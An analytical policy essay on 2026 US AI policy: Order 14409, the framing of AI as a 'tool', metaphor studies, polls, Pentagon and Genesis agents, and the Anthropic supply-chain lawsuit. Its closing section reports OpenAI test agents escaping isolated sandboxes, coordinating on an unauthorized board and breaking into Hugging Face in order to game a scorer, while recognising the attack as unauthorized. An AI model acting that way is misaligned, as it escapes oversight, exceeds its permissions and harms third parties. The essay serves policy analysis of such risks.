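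Kratsios said that the cyber risk was "here now", while the biological and nuclear threats might come with later models. All three are fields where a model can have dangerous skills. Loss of control doesn't fit in this list, because a model can exceed its instructions in any field. A government could test models thoroughly in all three fields and still not know whether they stay within the limits people set.

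### What Order 14409 contains

Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, followed on 2 June 2026. *White House Releases Executive Order on AI* (Pompilio, 2026) reports that Politico had published a nearly identical draft 11 days earlier. Trump's order turned the approach to Mythos into general policy. It required agencies to strengthen their networks and the Treasury to set up a clearinghouse where companies and officials would find software flaws and distribute repairs. Trump also wanted cybersecurity tools to reach places with little money for them, such as rural hospitals and community banks.

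He also told officials to develop classified benchmarks of "advanced cyber capabilities" by 1 August. A model that scores above a threshold becomes a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models qualify, after consulting Kratsios and others. Secrecy makes it harder for foreign governments to learn what the tests contain and for companies to train models to pass them, but it also prevents outside researchers from checking whether the tests are any good.

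Developers may then give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before they release it to "other trusted partners", such as companies that run critical infrastructure. The period is tied to that release, not the public release. A company could offer only a week or decline to take part.

The Congressional Research Service notes that NIST already had voluntary testing agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI, which gave it access to major models before and after release. The Service also warns that the new arrangement may have gaps if major developers refuse to join, if officials define covered models too narrowly, or if the review is too short to find the risks.

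Trump added that nothing in this part of the order authorizes mandatory licensing of AI models. The White House fact sheet *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* repeats the assurance and says the administration does not pick "winners and losers". The second claim is harder to reconcile with the trusted partners, whom officials help developers select. A bank that gets early access can repair its systems before its competitors do. Kratsios's worry about entrenching incumbents seems to apply here too.

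According to the Congressional Research Service, the administration has also required Anthropic to suspend access to a frontier model with advanced cyber skills. The clause against licensing evidently does not stop officials from acting against a particular model.

In the order's criminal section, Trump told the attorney general to prioritize cases against "anyone who utilizes AI" to break into or damage computers. This includes "employing AI agents" to obtain data unlawfully for a criminal purpose. The order mentions AI agents only here, as something a criminal uses.

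### What if nobody intended the harm?

Suppose a hospital chain asks an agent to find some missing invoices. The agent discovers a security flaw in a supplier's billing server, breaks in, copies the invoices and accidentally takes the server offline. The chain's finance manager wanted the invoices but never imagined a break-in.

Repairing software flaws would help most in this case. Once the clearinghouse has found a flaw and the supplier has installed a patch, the agent cannot exploit that flaw. The patch works equally well against a criminal and software that attacks without instructions to do so. This part of the order therefore protects against some losses of control, although its stated purpose is to defend systems against "external threats".

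The benchmarks would help less directly. They measure whether a model can break into a computer, and the hospital also needs to know whether it would do so unasked. The two are related, since a model that cannot break in will not do so by accident. An NSA tester might also notice during the 30 days that a model attacks computers outside the exercise. But the flaw in the billing server could be easy enough for a model far below the threshold to exploit, and the agent's behavior depends partly on the permissions and software that the hospital adds after the test.

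The criminal section would probably not apply to the finance manager. Federal computer-crime law mostly punishes people who intentionally access a computer without authorization, and wire fraud requires an intent to defraud, but she intended neither. A prosecutor would have a better case if she kept using the agent knowing that it had broken into servers before. The supplier could still sue the hospital for its losses. But Trump did not require anyone to report such an incident, so the government might never hear of it and other hospitals might keep using the same agent.

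The order would do even less if the agent did not have to break into anything. If the hospital had given it access to the payment system and it paid one invoice 400 times, there would be no flaw to patch and no unauthorized access to prosecute. The model would need no cyber skill to do this, so a cyber benchmark would not have identified it as dangerous.

A model can also escape its developer's control before the company sells it. Developers may ask whether a model still under development counts as covered, which could involve officials early. But the order counts the government's 30 days back from a planned release to partners, so it sets no such period for a model that a company keeps for its own research and doesn't plan to release.

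Trump addressed control more directly on 5 June, three days after the order. According to the Congressional Research Service, he told defense and intelligence agencies in a national security memorandum to ensure that the AI systems they adopt are "reliable, robust, steerable, and controllable". This requirement would cover an agent that pays an invoice 400 times if it worked for the Pentagon, but not the one at the hospital.

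## Does calling AI a tool make people worry less about losing control?

The administration's policy documents contain detailed plans for defending against hackers but very little about AI agents that exceed their instructions. The tool language may be part of the reason. If officials keep calling AI a tool, people may stop asking whether it could act against their wishes, because they don't expect tools to act on their own.

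The claim that calling AI a tool reduces concern about losing control could mean that the label makes the public worry less, or that it changes what officials and agencies work on. The second could be true even if the first is false, because an agency can neglect a danger that most voters fear.

Testing the version about the public requires an experiment. Suppose 1,000 people read about software that renews a family's insurance. Half of them, picked at random, read about "a tool the family uses to renew its policies", and the other half read about "an agent that renews the family's policies". Everyone then rates how likely the software is to do something the family did not want. Since the two accounts differ only in wording, a clear difference in the ratings would come from the wording. The researcher should also ask the same people again a few weeks later, because an effect that fades within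 hours can't have much influence on politics.

Researchers can't randomly assign White House officials to describe AI in different terms. Testing whether calling AI a tool makes officials worry less about losing control therefore requires evidence of what they proposed, dropped, and funded, and of the reasons they gave one another.

### Experiments on metaphor

The best-known experiments of this kind are about crime. Thibodeau and Boroditsky (2011), in *Metaphors We Think With*, gave 485 students a short report on rising crime in an invented city. Half read that crime was a wild beast preying on the city, and half read that it was a virus infecting the city, with identical statistics in both versions. Asked what the city should do, 74 percent of the beast group favored enforcement, such as more police or harsher penalties, compared with 56 percent of the virus group. The rest of each group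 favored social reforms such as better schools. Only 3 percent named the metaphor as the most influential part of the report.

In a second experiment, with 253 adults online, changing a single word produced a similar gap, 71 percent to 54 percent. The gap disappeared in a third experiment, where people only thought of a synonym for "beast" or "virus" before reading about crime, so the metaphor apparently had to describe crime to have an effect.

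In a fourth experiment, more relevant to officials, people chose one aspect of Addison's problem to investigate. Forty percent of the beast group picked the police or the prisons, compared with 22 percent of the virus group. By analogy, an official who thinks of AI as a tool might look for people who misuse it, find some, and never look for agents that misbehave on their own.

However, other researchers could not reproduce the metaphor's main effect in any of four experiments, one in Dutch and three in English (Steen, Reijnierse and Burgers, 2014, *When Do Natural Language Metaphors Influence Reasoning?*). They added a group who read only that crime was a "problem". In the largest experiment, with 1,026 people, participants picked their two favorite policies. The average number that involved enforcement was 1.05 for people who read "beast", 1.09 for "virus" and 1.10 for "problem". In the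 two experiments that measured opinions beforehand, people moved toward enforcement after reading about crime, whichever word they saw.

Thibodeau and Boroditsky (2015), in *Measuring Effects of Metaphor in a Dynamic Opinion Landscape*, replied that public opinion had shifted. In 2011, people had rated a neighborhood watch, one of the five policies on offer, as closer to enforcement, but by 2014 they rated it as closer to reform. When the researchers reclassified it and combined part of Steen's data with a new sample, 34.0 percent of the beast group chose enforcement, against 29.6 percent of the virus group. The effect had seemed to run the other way under the old classification, so the result is not very convincing, because its direction depends on how one answer is coded.

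They therefore ran another experiment without the neighborhood watch, in which 521 people chose between street patrols and education. Patrols were the choice of 61.0 percent of the beast group and 53.4 percent of the virus group. They reported a statistically significant effect, though in a simple comparison of the two groups, the 7.6-point difference has a margin of error of about 8.5 points. In 2011 they had claimed that a metaphor could matter more than the difference between Democrats and Republicans. In the new experiment the two parties differed by 22 points, almost three times the difference between the two metaphor groups.

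So a metaphor probably has at most a small effect on opinions about crime. If responses to "tool" and "agent" also differ by about 7.6 points, a researcher would need about 660 people in each group to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference. The insurance experiment, with 500 in each group, would be a little too small.

The effect could be larger for AI than for crime. Steen and colleagues suggest that a metaphor may matter only when people need it to understand the subject, and most people understand burglary better than they understand a language model. But the effect could also be smaller. When Thibodeau and Boroditsky put the metaphor at the end of the report instead of the beginning, it didn't change what people chose to investigate. People who have already read about runaway agents may interpret Kratsios's speech in light of what they know. They will also hear others describe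 AI as dangerous, while the participants in Addison's crime problem read one description and then answered.

*From tools to thieves* (2025) asked people for their own metaphors for AI, because people often struggle to describe their attitudes directly. According to the paper, some people call AI a powerful tool that belongs in the workplace, some treat it as an assistant or companion, and others see it as a threat to their livelihood. This kind of research can show which words go with which attitudes, but not that the words came first, since somebody who already likes AI may call it a tool for that reason.

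### What Americans told pollsters

If the tool framing had greatly reduced concern, we might expect to see this in the polls of 2025 and 2026. They show a worried public:

- **April 2025 and March 2026.** Quinnipiac University asked adults whether AI would do more harm than good in their day-to-day lives. The share expecting more harm rose from 44 to 55 percent, according to Birnbaum (2026), in *More than half of the U.S. says AI is likely to harm*. In March, Quinnipiac reached 1,397 people by phone, with a margin of error of 3.3 points.
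- **15–18 May 2026.** The pollsters behind Fox News' *Voters see AI regulation as urgent, rank safeguards ahead of innovation* (2026) asked 1,002 registered voters what regulation should put first. Protecting the public interest got 80 percent and promoting innovation 19 percent, with a margin of 3 points.
- **September 2026.** Two-thirds of voters put safe use of AI ahead of competition with China, according to Stagwell's *September Harvard Caps / Harris Poll* (2026).
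- **29 September 2026.** Among registered voters, 71 percent preferred candidates who support stricter AI guardrails, as the headline of Quinnipiac University Poll's *Generic Ballot For Control Of U.S. House* (2026) announces.
- **30 September 2026.** In Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 73 percent of adults were very or somewhat concerned that future AI systems could threaten human survival.
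- **October 2026.** A third of Americans saw a high risk of human extinction from the growth of AI, and 73 percent a high risk of AI hacking secure computer systems, in the ABC News, Washington Post and Ipsos poll covered by The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers*.

These questions measure different worries. The 71 percent figure became well known because news reports, including one by Hindustan Times, put it next to Trump's decision to rename AI. They also included the finding that 73 percent would oppose a new data center in their community. (The other 73 percent figure, on human survival, comes from a separate Quinnipiac release.) In WSHU's *AI safety, data centers emerge as issues for voters, poll finds* (2026), the Quinnipiac analyst Tim Malloy paraphrased the guardrails question as a choice between a candidate who wants to "slow it down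 a bit" and one who is "more go, go, go". A voter could pick the first because she fears for her job or her children. Malloy attributed the opposition to data centers mainly to worries about the environment, noise and energy. Neither figure measures how many people fear losing control of AI.

The question about human survival comes closer to measuring worry about losing control, although a person might be thinking of a terrorist who uses AI to make a virus. Quinnipiac also asked which worried people more, and 52 percent said humans using AI to harm humanity, while 33 percent said autonomous AI agents doing so. This poll result best fits the tool framing, since most people who chose between the two named the human user. Officials may have persuaded some of them, or people may have reached this view through experiences such as scam calls that use cloned voices. People had to pick one, so the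 52 percent may include many who also worry a good deal about agents.

These polls don't measure how worried people would have been if officials had talked differently. Two years of speeches about autonomous agents might have left 85 percent fearing for human survival, in which case the tool framing lowered the figure by 12 points, or the figure might have been 73 percent anyway, in which case the framing had no effect. The polls do rule out the strongest claim, that talk of tools left little concern about AI. They are compatible with a small effect, like the one in the later crime experiments, or with no effect.

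Comparing the parties provides slightly better evidence. Republicans are presumably more receptive to the administration, so a successful framing should reassure them most. In the ABC News, Washington Post and Ipsos poll, 24 percent of Republicans and 40 percent of Democrats saw a high risk of extinction. But Republicans may have been calmer about AI before Trump returned to office. Checking this would require answers to the same question from 2024. If the figures then had been 30 and 32 percent, for example, Republican concern would have fallen by 6 points while Democratic concern rose by 8, widening the gap by 14 points.

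Even that would not isolate the effect of the word "tool", because Trump has also called warnings about AI a "hoax", and a loyal Republican might believe him without having heard any of Kratsios's speeches. Some evidence also suggests that people notice the administration's priorities without adopting them. *Trump and AI* (2026), an online poll of 1,007 likely voters from mid-September, found that 55 percent thought Trump put innovation first and 13 percent thought he put safety first. Yet 76 percent put safety first themselves, as did 73 percent of Republicans. Online samples can be unrepresentative, so these figures may be imprecise.

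People may also care more about what an AI system does than about what officials call it. Rutgers' *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don't Want It in Charge* found that Americans are far less comfortable with AI making decisions about them than with using it themselves. If a hospital's software rejects a patient's operation, calling it a tool probably won't reassure her.

### Other reasons officials might neglect the problem

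Officials hear AI described as a tool more often than voters do, and many of them write those descriptions. The framing could therefore affect their work even if it barely affects the public. But at least four other things could explain why they paid so little attention to loss of control.

The first alternative explanation is competition with China. An official who thinks a six-month delay could end America's lead will resist anything that slows American companies, whatever he calls AI. This explains opposition to pauses and compulsory reviews fairly well. It explains the neglect of research into making agents obey less well, because that research need not delay anyone and reliable agents are easier to sell abroad.

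Ties to industry could also matter. Birnbaum reports that the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, put tens of millions of dollars into the 2026 midterm elections to help AI-friendly candidates and lobby for light regulation. Officials such as David Sacks also came from the tech industry. But AI companies don't all want the same thing. At the UN Security Council, Kratsios opposed new global bodies in the same session where the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic had asked for cooperation, so he was not simply following those two.

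Distrust of regulation probably explains more than the tool framing does. Kratsios's objections to rules about risk would lead him to reject binding rules about control even if he took the danger seriously. This explanation also fits the June 2026 cybersecurity order, in which Trump kept early access to models voluntary although his officials considered the cyber threat urgent.

Finally, officials may doubt that AGI is near. An official who expects uncontrollable AI in 2060 could reasonably spend this year's budget on stopping hackers. Kratsios's preference for technology that people can apply today suggests a similar view. But he was willing to prepare for biological threats from future models, and an agent far less capable than AGI can still delete the wrong files.

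These explanations don't account for one omission in Trump's June order, which includes benchmarks for hacking but none for whether a model obeys a command to stop. Testing obedience would burden companies no more than testing hacking, and would help China no more. The tool framing might help explain the omission if officials were thinking about attackers who use AI. But they may simply have started with the most immediate danger, after Claude Mythos had shown how good models had become at finding software flaws.

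### Cause or result?

The tool framing may be a result of these other beliefs. Someone who wants to outbuild China, dislikes regulators and expects no superintelligence soon has good reason to call AI a tool, because the word makes AI sound useful and familiar and suggests that existing laws are enough. Those beliefs would then explain both why they use the word and why they worry less about losing control, and changing the word wouldn't make them worry more.

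Kratsios's history gives this some support. The drone program he praised to the Senate dates from Trump's first term, well before chatbots became popular, so his preference for regulating particular uses probably does not come from the way he now talks about AI. The administration's documents also suggest that the framing does not have a strong effect. In the Action Plan, the White House both promoted the American AI stack and asked for research on controlling AI, so using this vocabulary did not stop officials from thinking about control.

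But a word that reflects one person's views can also shape the thinking of people who did not choose it. Suppose a new analyst at an intelligence agency is assigned to study "SI-enabled threats". She may have no views on China or regulation, but she will probably take the phrase at face value and list hostile governments and criminals. Six months later, her agency will know a lot about them and nothing about its own agents. This resembles the crime experiment in which people chose what to investigate. Neither Steen's four experiments nor the two in the 2015 reply repeated that part, so it is weaker evidence than its relevance might suggest. Still, it implies that the wording of an assignment or an order may matter more than the wording of a speech.

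Internal records could help to separate the explanations:

| Possible main cause | What the records should show |
|---|---|
| Tool framing | Staff planned only for human attackers, while offices that described AI as an agent did more work on control |
| Competition with China | Officials rejected proposals that would delay companies and accepted those that would not |
| Ties to industry | Companies' requests reappeared in the orders, and policy changed when the requests did |
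| Distrust of regulation | Officials rejected binding rules for every kind of risk, but accepted research and voluntary tests |
| Doubts that AGI is near | Officials cited distant forecasts, and spent more on control when the forecasts got shorter |

Drafts would be especially useful. If an early version of the June order included a test of whether agents obey, a comment in the margin might show why somebody deleted it. "This will delay us by three months" would suggest that the reason was competition with China, while "who would be the attacker here?" would suggest that it was the tool framing. The draft that Politico published came too late in the process to help much. Agency emails and budget requests may become public sooner than White House papers, which usually stay closed for at least five years after a president leaves office.

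The renaming of AI as "Super Intelligence" offers a rough test, because the new name sounds much less like a tool. If words strongly influence what agencies look for, their work on loss of control should grow even where the budget and the people in charge stay the same. Any growth would be hard to attribute to the name, though, because officials had also just spent a summer reading about AI agents that broke into other people's computers.

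## How does the framing fit the government's own use of AI agents?

From November 2025 onward, Trump and his officials planned to use AI agents to run scientific experiments and help command battles, while continuing to call AI a tool. They also began work on common standards for agents and fought the AI company Anthropic in court over who decides what its models may do for the military.

### Experiments in the Genesis Mission

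Trump launched the Genesis Mission on 24 November 2025 and compared its urgency to that of the Manhattan Project. In his order, which Ballotpedia reproduces in full, he told the Energy Department to train scientific models on federal data and to "create AI agents to test new hypotheses". The agents would also explore possible designs, evaluate experimental results and automate other research steps.

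An agent could do much of this on a computer, but Trump also wanted AI to operate laboratory equipment. He gave the energy secretary 240 days, until 22 July 2026, to review which federal laboratories have robots capable of "AI-directed experimentation and manufacturing". The secretary had until 21 August to try to demonstrate a first version of the platform on at least one scientific problem.

The White House fact sheet *President Donald J. Trump Unveils the Genesis Mission* calls the system a "closed-loop AI experimentation platform". In a closed loop, the result of one experiment determines the next without waiting for a person. Suppose a laboratory wants a battery fluid that works in extreme cold. An agent picks a mixture, a robot blends and freezes it, a sensor measures how well it conducts electricity, and the agent uses the reading to choose the next one. If each round takes 15 minutes,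 the laboratory tests 672 mixtures a week. This greatly helps a chemist who reads the results every Monday, but if one of Tuesday's mixtures gives off a toxic gas, only an alarm or limit set beforehand will keep the agent from making more of it.

The energy secretary is responsible for the platform and may appoint somebody to oversee it day to day. Kratsios provides general leadership as the president's assistant for science and technology. Trump required "the highest standards of vetting and authorization" for users and collaborators seeking access. He set no similar rule for the agents, such as one specifying which experiments they may start or when they need a person's approval. The secretary's yearly report must cover the platform's capabilities, users, discoveries and partnerships, but doesn't have to mention unexpected behavior by the agents.

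These omissions prove little, since executive orders seldom include laboratory procedures. The platform must also meet federal cybersecurity standards, which could restrict software as well as people. But the order describes AI's role less cautiously than Kratsios did. He told the House about scientists automating experiments, while the order's term "AI-directed" implies that AI is in charge of them. The White House fact sheet nevertheless calls AI "a scientific tool" and lists designing experiments among the things it can do.

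### Agents at the Pentagon

On 9 January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth issued an AI strategy for the Department of War (2026), the administration's name for the Defense Department. He ordered seven "pace-setting projects", two of which are about agents. Enterprise Agents would produce a playbook for using agents in the department's administrative work. Agent Network would develop agents for battle management and decision support, "from campaign planning to kill chain execution". A kill chain is the series of steps from finding a target to attacking it and checking the result.

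The phrase "decision support" fits the tool framing well, because an officer still makes the decision. "Kill chain execution" is harder to reconcile with it, because one step in a kill chain is the attack. An agent could take part without firing anything, for instance by working out which drone can reach a target first and sending the coordinates to its pilot. Hegseth did not specify which steps an agent may carry out alone, though other military rules may do so. In February, according to WFMD, Pentagon spokesman Sean Parnell said the department did not want to develop autonomous weapons "that operate without human involvement".

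Holland & Knight's *Department of War's Artificial Intelligence-First Agenda* (2026) notes that each project has a single accountable leader, who reports every month to the deputy secretary and to Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering. These leaders supervise projects, so an agent's immediate supervisor would presumably be whoever uses it. Hegseth wanted the monthly reports to focus on how quickly the projects deploy AI, and future funding to depend mainly on how much people use the systems and how much the systems help missions. An agent that often ignored orders would probably do badly on helping missions, but one that rarely ignored them might not.

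Hegseth also wrote that the department must accept that moving too slowly is riskier than "imperfect alignment". If he meant the alignment of AI systems with people's aims, he was acknowledging that military AI may not do what people want and accepting that danger. But the sentence comes in a passage about speed, and he may have meant only agreement among Pentagon offices, which officials also call alignment.

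His other instructions leave less time for checking agents under either reading. He wanted the newest models in use within 30 days of public release. He listed testing and certification among the possible "blockers" to remove, and set up a board that can waive any requirement not set by statute.

When Kratsios described the same effort to the Milken Institute in May 2026, he called the AI models tools for "our war fighters". He said the Pentagon had long depended on a single supplier for models on classified networks, which was not in its interest. Officials had spent two months on the problem, he said, and had just announced that all the other major AI companies had agreed to supply models. His description is accurate when an analyst uses a model to summarize intercepted messages, but the Pentagon could also use the same model to build an agent for the Agent Network.

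### Civilian agencies

It is equally hard to tell from a civilian agency's purchase of a model whether staff only ask it questions or let it change files as an agent.

On 29 September 2026, Trump presented America.gov, a portal meant to bring federal information and services together. He appeared with Joe Gebbia, the government's chief design officer, according to Open Magazine's *Artificial No More, Donald Trump Renames AI ‘Super Intelligence’* (2026). Trump ordered agencies to move major public services onto the portal, which will use AI to make them easier to reach.

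Whether such a portal is an agent depends on what it does for the visitor. Suppose a widow wants to claim survivor benefits. If the portal finds the right form, she is using a tool. If it also fills in the form, requests her husband's records from another agency and submits the claim, it is acting for her. She might well prefer this, but a mistake in the form could cost her a month's benefits before she sees it, and she would need to know whether to complain to the benefits agency, the records agency or whoever runs the portal.

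### Standards for agents

Kratsios wanted the AI Agent Standards Initiative, which he announced in New Delhi in February 2026, to help develop "industry-led, open, and secure" standards.

Secure standards for agents would almost certainly have to cover identity and authorization. Identity means that other systems can determine which agent is acting and for whom. Authorization sets what the agent may do, for how long, and who can withdraw its permission. If the widow's agent logs in with her password, the benefits agency cannot distinguish the agent from her, so it cannot let the agent read her file while stopping it from changing her bank details.

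A disputed case at the Pentagon shows why identity matters. International Business Times UK's *Accenture Contractor Allegedly Linked Personal Claude AI Agent to Pentagon System* (2026) cites an October 2026 WIRED report that an Accenture contractor had connected a personal Claude Code agent to a system on the Pentagon's unclassified network. The agent reportedly ran there for about two months and appears to have sent passwords and a map of the network to an outside website. Accenture says an independent investigation found the allegations without merit.

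If WIRED's account is right, the contractor's credentials gave the agent administrative access, and the system may have attributed everything the agent did to the contractor. An agent with a separate identity and narrower permissions might still have sent something it shouldn't have, but it would have had access to less, and investigators could have traced its actions more easily.

When Kratsios announced the initiative, he did not mention agents that depart from their instructions. Authorization standards, like software patches, would still protect people from some of these agents, but not from one that does harm within its permissions, such as the hospital agent that pays one invoice 400 times. To prevent this, the government would also need to test whether agents follow instructions. CAISI could develop standards for both authorization and testing.

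### The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon

The Pentagon began using Claude in 2024, according to a court order quoted in The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026). The Pentagon and Anthropic later fell out because the Pentagon wanted to use Claude for anything lawful, while Anthropic would not allow its use for mass surveillance of Americans or lethal autonomous weapons.

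- **September 2025.** The Pentagon insisted on "all lawful uses", according to Anthropic's later court petition, which The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label* summarizes. Anthropic says it agreed to drop every restriction except those two.
- **January 2026.** In his AI strategy, Hegseth ordered officials to put "any lawful use" language into all the department's contracts for AI services within 180 days.
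- **Late February.** Hegseth threatened to designate Anthropic either as essential to national security, under the Defense Production Act, or as a supply chain risk. Both threats appear in *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk “Designation”*, from the law firm Wiley.
- **27 February.** Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products.
- **3 March.** Hegseth formally determined that Anthropic was a supply chain risk, and on 4 March he notified the company under two separate laws. Anthropic challenged both designations in court.
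- **27 August.** Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco struck down one designation, Trump's government-wide ban, and an order from Hegseth that barred military contractors from any business with Anthropic.
- **25 September.** A federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one.
- **13 October.** Anthropic asked the full appeals court to hear the case again.
- **18 November.** The administration urged the court to refuse, as Foretek (2026), in *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*, reported.

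Hegseth's two threats in February were hard to reconcile, since one would have treated Claude as something the country needs and the other as a danger to it. A supply chain risk label normally applies to firms with ties to foreign adversaries, according to Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). The label lets the Pentagon remove Claude from its systems and forbid contractors to use it in their work for the department, but other agencies can still buy it. The two rulings are compatible because they concern different laws, and the government needs only one valid designation to keep Claude out of military work.

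By 20 November 2026, the appeals court had not decided whether to rehear the case. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, expected a rehearing because the court had reversed pro-executive rulings in three major cases since 2018. On 20 November, Michael told CNBC that Anthropic was "definitely" still a supply chain risk.

### Who decides what a tool may do?

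The Pentagon's main argument is that it must be the one to decide "what functions are safe for its AI ...", as Lin summarized it in the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Motion for Preliminary Injunction*, an early ruling for Anthropic. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, defends this position for the America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to Trump. He accepts that a company may criticize the government and decline its business, but objects to a supplier keeping control over lawful military uses of a system the military depends on.

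This argument has some merit. Elected governments are accountable for how they fight, and most people would not want a missile manufacturer to approve each launch. But suppliers often restrict how customers use their products. A rental company can forbid customers to drive its vans off-road, and a customer who dislikes the rule can rent elsewhere. The Pentagon could likewise have ended its contract with Anthropic and kept buying from other companies. Freedom Bunker quotes Michael as answering that the department's suppliers include weapons developers, who cannot use Claude for what the department needs.

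Michael said that Anthropic's terms prohibit "battlefield management applications" and weapons development, while Anthropic says it kept only the two limits on surveillance and lethal autonomous warfare. The terms would rule out most of what Hegseth wants from the Agent Network if Michael is right, but only agents that attack people by themselves if Anthropic is right. Parnell had said the Pentagon did not want such agents, so in that case the dispute over weapons may have been more about who sets the limits than about any planned use.

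The rental van comparison is weak in one respect, because a van will still drive off-road if the customer breaks the rule, while Anthropic can build its limits into Claude so that the model refuses. The appeals court relied heavily on this point. ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) quotes Judge Gregory Katsas's opinion that the department "reasonably feared" Anthropic might design Claude to prevent it from performing national-security functions. The government dropped its claim that Anthropic could manipulate the military version after deployment, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026). The court still found it sufficient that Anthropic trains the model and could in theory supply updates. It also cited Claude's reported refusals of government requests, although Anthropic later resolved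 those incidents.

Katsas was also troubled by the prospect of "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" during military operations, according to Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026). Hegseth had raised the same danger. His worry that an AI system might not do what its user wants is close to a worry about loss of control. He blamed people at Anthropic for it, so he could still call Claude a tool, though one that someone else controls. But an officer whose model stops halfway through an operation has the same problem whether the cause is a company's policy or a fault that nobody understands.

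Judge Lin was less persuaded by the government and called the evidence for the designation "slim" in the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). She found that officials had retaliated against Anthropic for its views. According to Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026), she also noted that the Pentagon kept seeking work with the company after the designation, which would be unusual if it suspected the company of sabotage.

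In her appeals court dissent, Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson argued that the law does not treat "honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions" as a supply chain risk (Formosa Deportiva, *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*). The majority did not doubt Anthropic's good intentions, but held that the law depends on what a company does, not why.

### The argument about reliability

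Anthropic's argument about autonomous weapons is also partly factual. In its *Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2026), the company says it has never tested Claude for lethal autonomous warfare and is not confident that it would work "reliably or safely" there. A court could decide that the government may disregard this warning, but the ruling would not make Claude more reliable or safer for that use.

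Suppose a drone watches a road that 1,000 vehicles use in a day, ten of them enemy trucks, and its software classifies 98 percent of each kind correctly. The software will flag about ten enemy trucks and about 20 of the 990 civilian vehicles, because there are so many more civilian vehicles. An officer who looks at the 30 flagged vehicles can probably discard most of the mistakes, while a weapon that attacks them without human review would hit about 20 civilian vehicles.

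Anthropic objects to mass surveillance for a different reason, which is that it considers domestic surveillance a violation of fundamental rights. Better software would not resolve that objection and might strengthen it, since reliable surveillance is more effective. But the reliability argument against autonomous weapons would no longer be convincing if Claude became very good at telling trucks apart.

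The Pentagon can reasonably reply that it knows more about weapons than Anthropic does and can run its own tests. Anthropic itself says it has no test results showing that Claude fails. The appeals court left this judgement to Hegseth and considered weighing the risks of new technology part of his job (Krumins and Ligon, 2026, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*). The ruling settles who decides, at least for now, but the decision still requires good evidence about what the model does. Hegseth had made that evidence harder to collect by treating testing as a possible obstacle and giving the department 30 days to put new models into use.

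### Can a tool act on its own?

The government can let agents act on its orders and still call them tools. Navies have used self-steering torpedoes since the Second World War, and everyone regards them as weapons that people use. An officer chooses the target and is responsible for the result. An energy secretary could be responsible for a laboratory agent in much the same way, even if the agent picks every mixture itself.

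But such weapons can also endanger the people who use them. In October 1944 the American submarine *Tang* fired a torpedo that curved back and sank it, though nobody had misused the torpedo and no enemy had interfered with it. Many later torpedoes have a device that shuts them down if they turn back toward the vessel that fired them. The tool framing allows for a safeguard like this, but someone who thinks only about who is using the torpedo, and against whom, has little reason to install one.

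Standards for agent identity and authorization are a safeguard of this kind. By supporting secure standards, Kratsios in effect concedes that somebody has to limit the actions agents take. This is a fairly modest concession, since administrators have long given ordinary programs their own accounts with restricted access, partly to guard against hackers. But an agent chooses its own steps, so the limits also have to cover actions that neither its user nor an attacker intended.

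Kratsios can therefore call agents tools and support limits on them without contradicting himself. Officials would contradict themselves if they also claimed that an AI system causes harm only when its user misuses it. Hegseth could hardly claim this, because he has warned that a model might shut down mid-operation while the soldiers relying on it were using it as intended.

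## What did officials say when AI agents acted without authorization?

In the summer of 2026, AI agents that OpenAI and Anthropic were testing broke into other organizations' computers. No customer had misused the agents, and no foreign government was behind the attacks. Officials mostly responded by telling the companies to take responsibility for their products. That helps settle who should pay but does less to stop agents from doing things nobody asked them to do.

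### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July, OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could hack. The agents worked on ExploitGym, a set of exercises in which an agent must exploit a flaw in a program to obtain a secret code. OpenAI meant most of the agents to work alone, on isolated virtual computers without internet access. But some found ways to exchange messages and get online, and on 11 July they began breaking into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models and data. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) calls these "dangerous actions that no human directed".

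OpenAI let three outside researchers investigate on its premises for six days. Two came from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, and one from Redwood Research, which studies how to control them. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) counted roughly 1,200 agents on an unauthorized message board. The agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files there in about five days, and some 700 of them joined the attack.

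The agents were apparently trying to cheat on the test. They had already worked out how to produce the secret codes, but they believed an automated scorer would also check how they had obtained them. They hoped to find clues about the scorer on Hugging Face. OpenAI's version of the scorer did not make that check, so the break-in could not have improved their results.

Hugging Face employee Adrien Carreira concluded that the agent "wasn't trying to break things" (Fortune, 2026). Wijk and colleagues found that agents recognized the attack as out of scope and unethical, but joined anyway to help the others on the board. One agent wrote in its reasoning, "This is arguably unauthorized." Both findings can be true, since an agent can knowingly act without authorization and still not intend any damage.

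The researchers mostly looked at a single week, and OpenAI could remove non-public information from their report, though they wrote that it had removed nothing important beyond what they noted in the text. Their evidence that no person ordered the attack is still fairly strong, because they took no payment and received more than a thousand complete transcripts.

People at OpenAI did make mistakes that contributed to it:

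- **Weaker safeguards.** OpenAI tested the models with fewer safeguards than it uses in its public products, because it wanted to see what they could do. In its technical report, OpenAI concluded that the guardrails on its public products would have detected the attack as unsafe.
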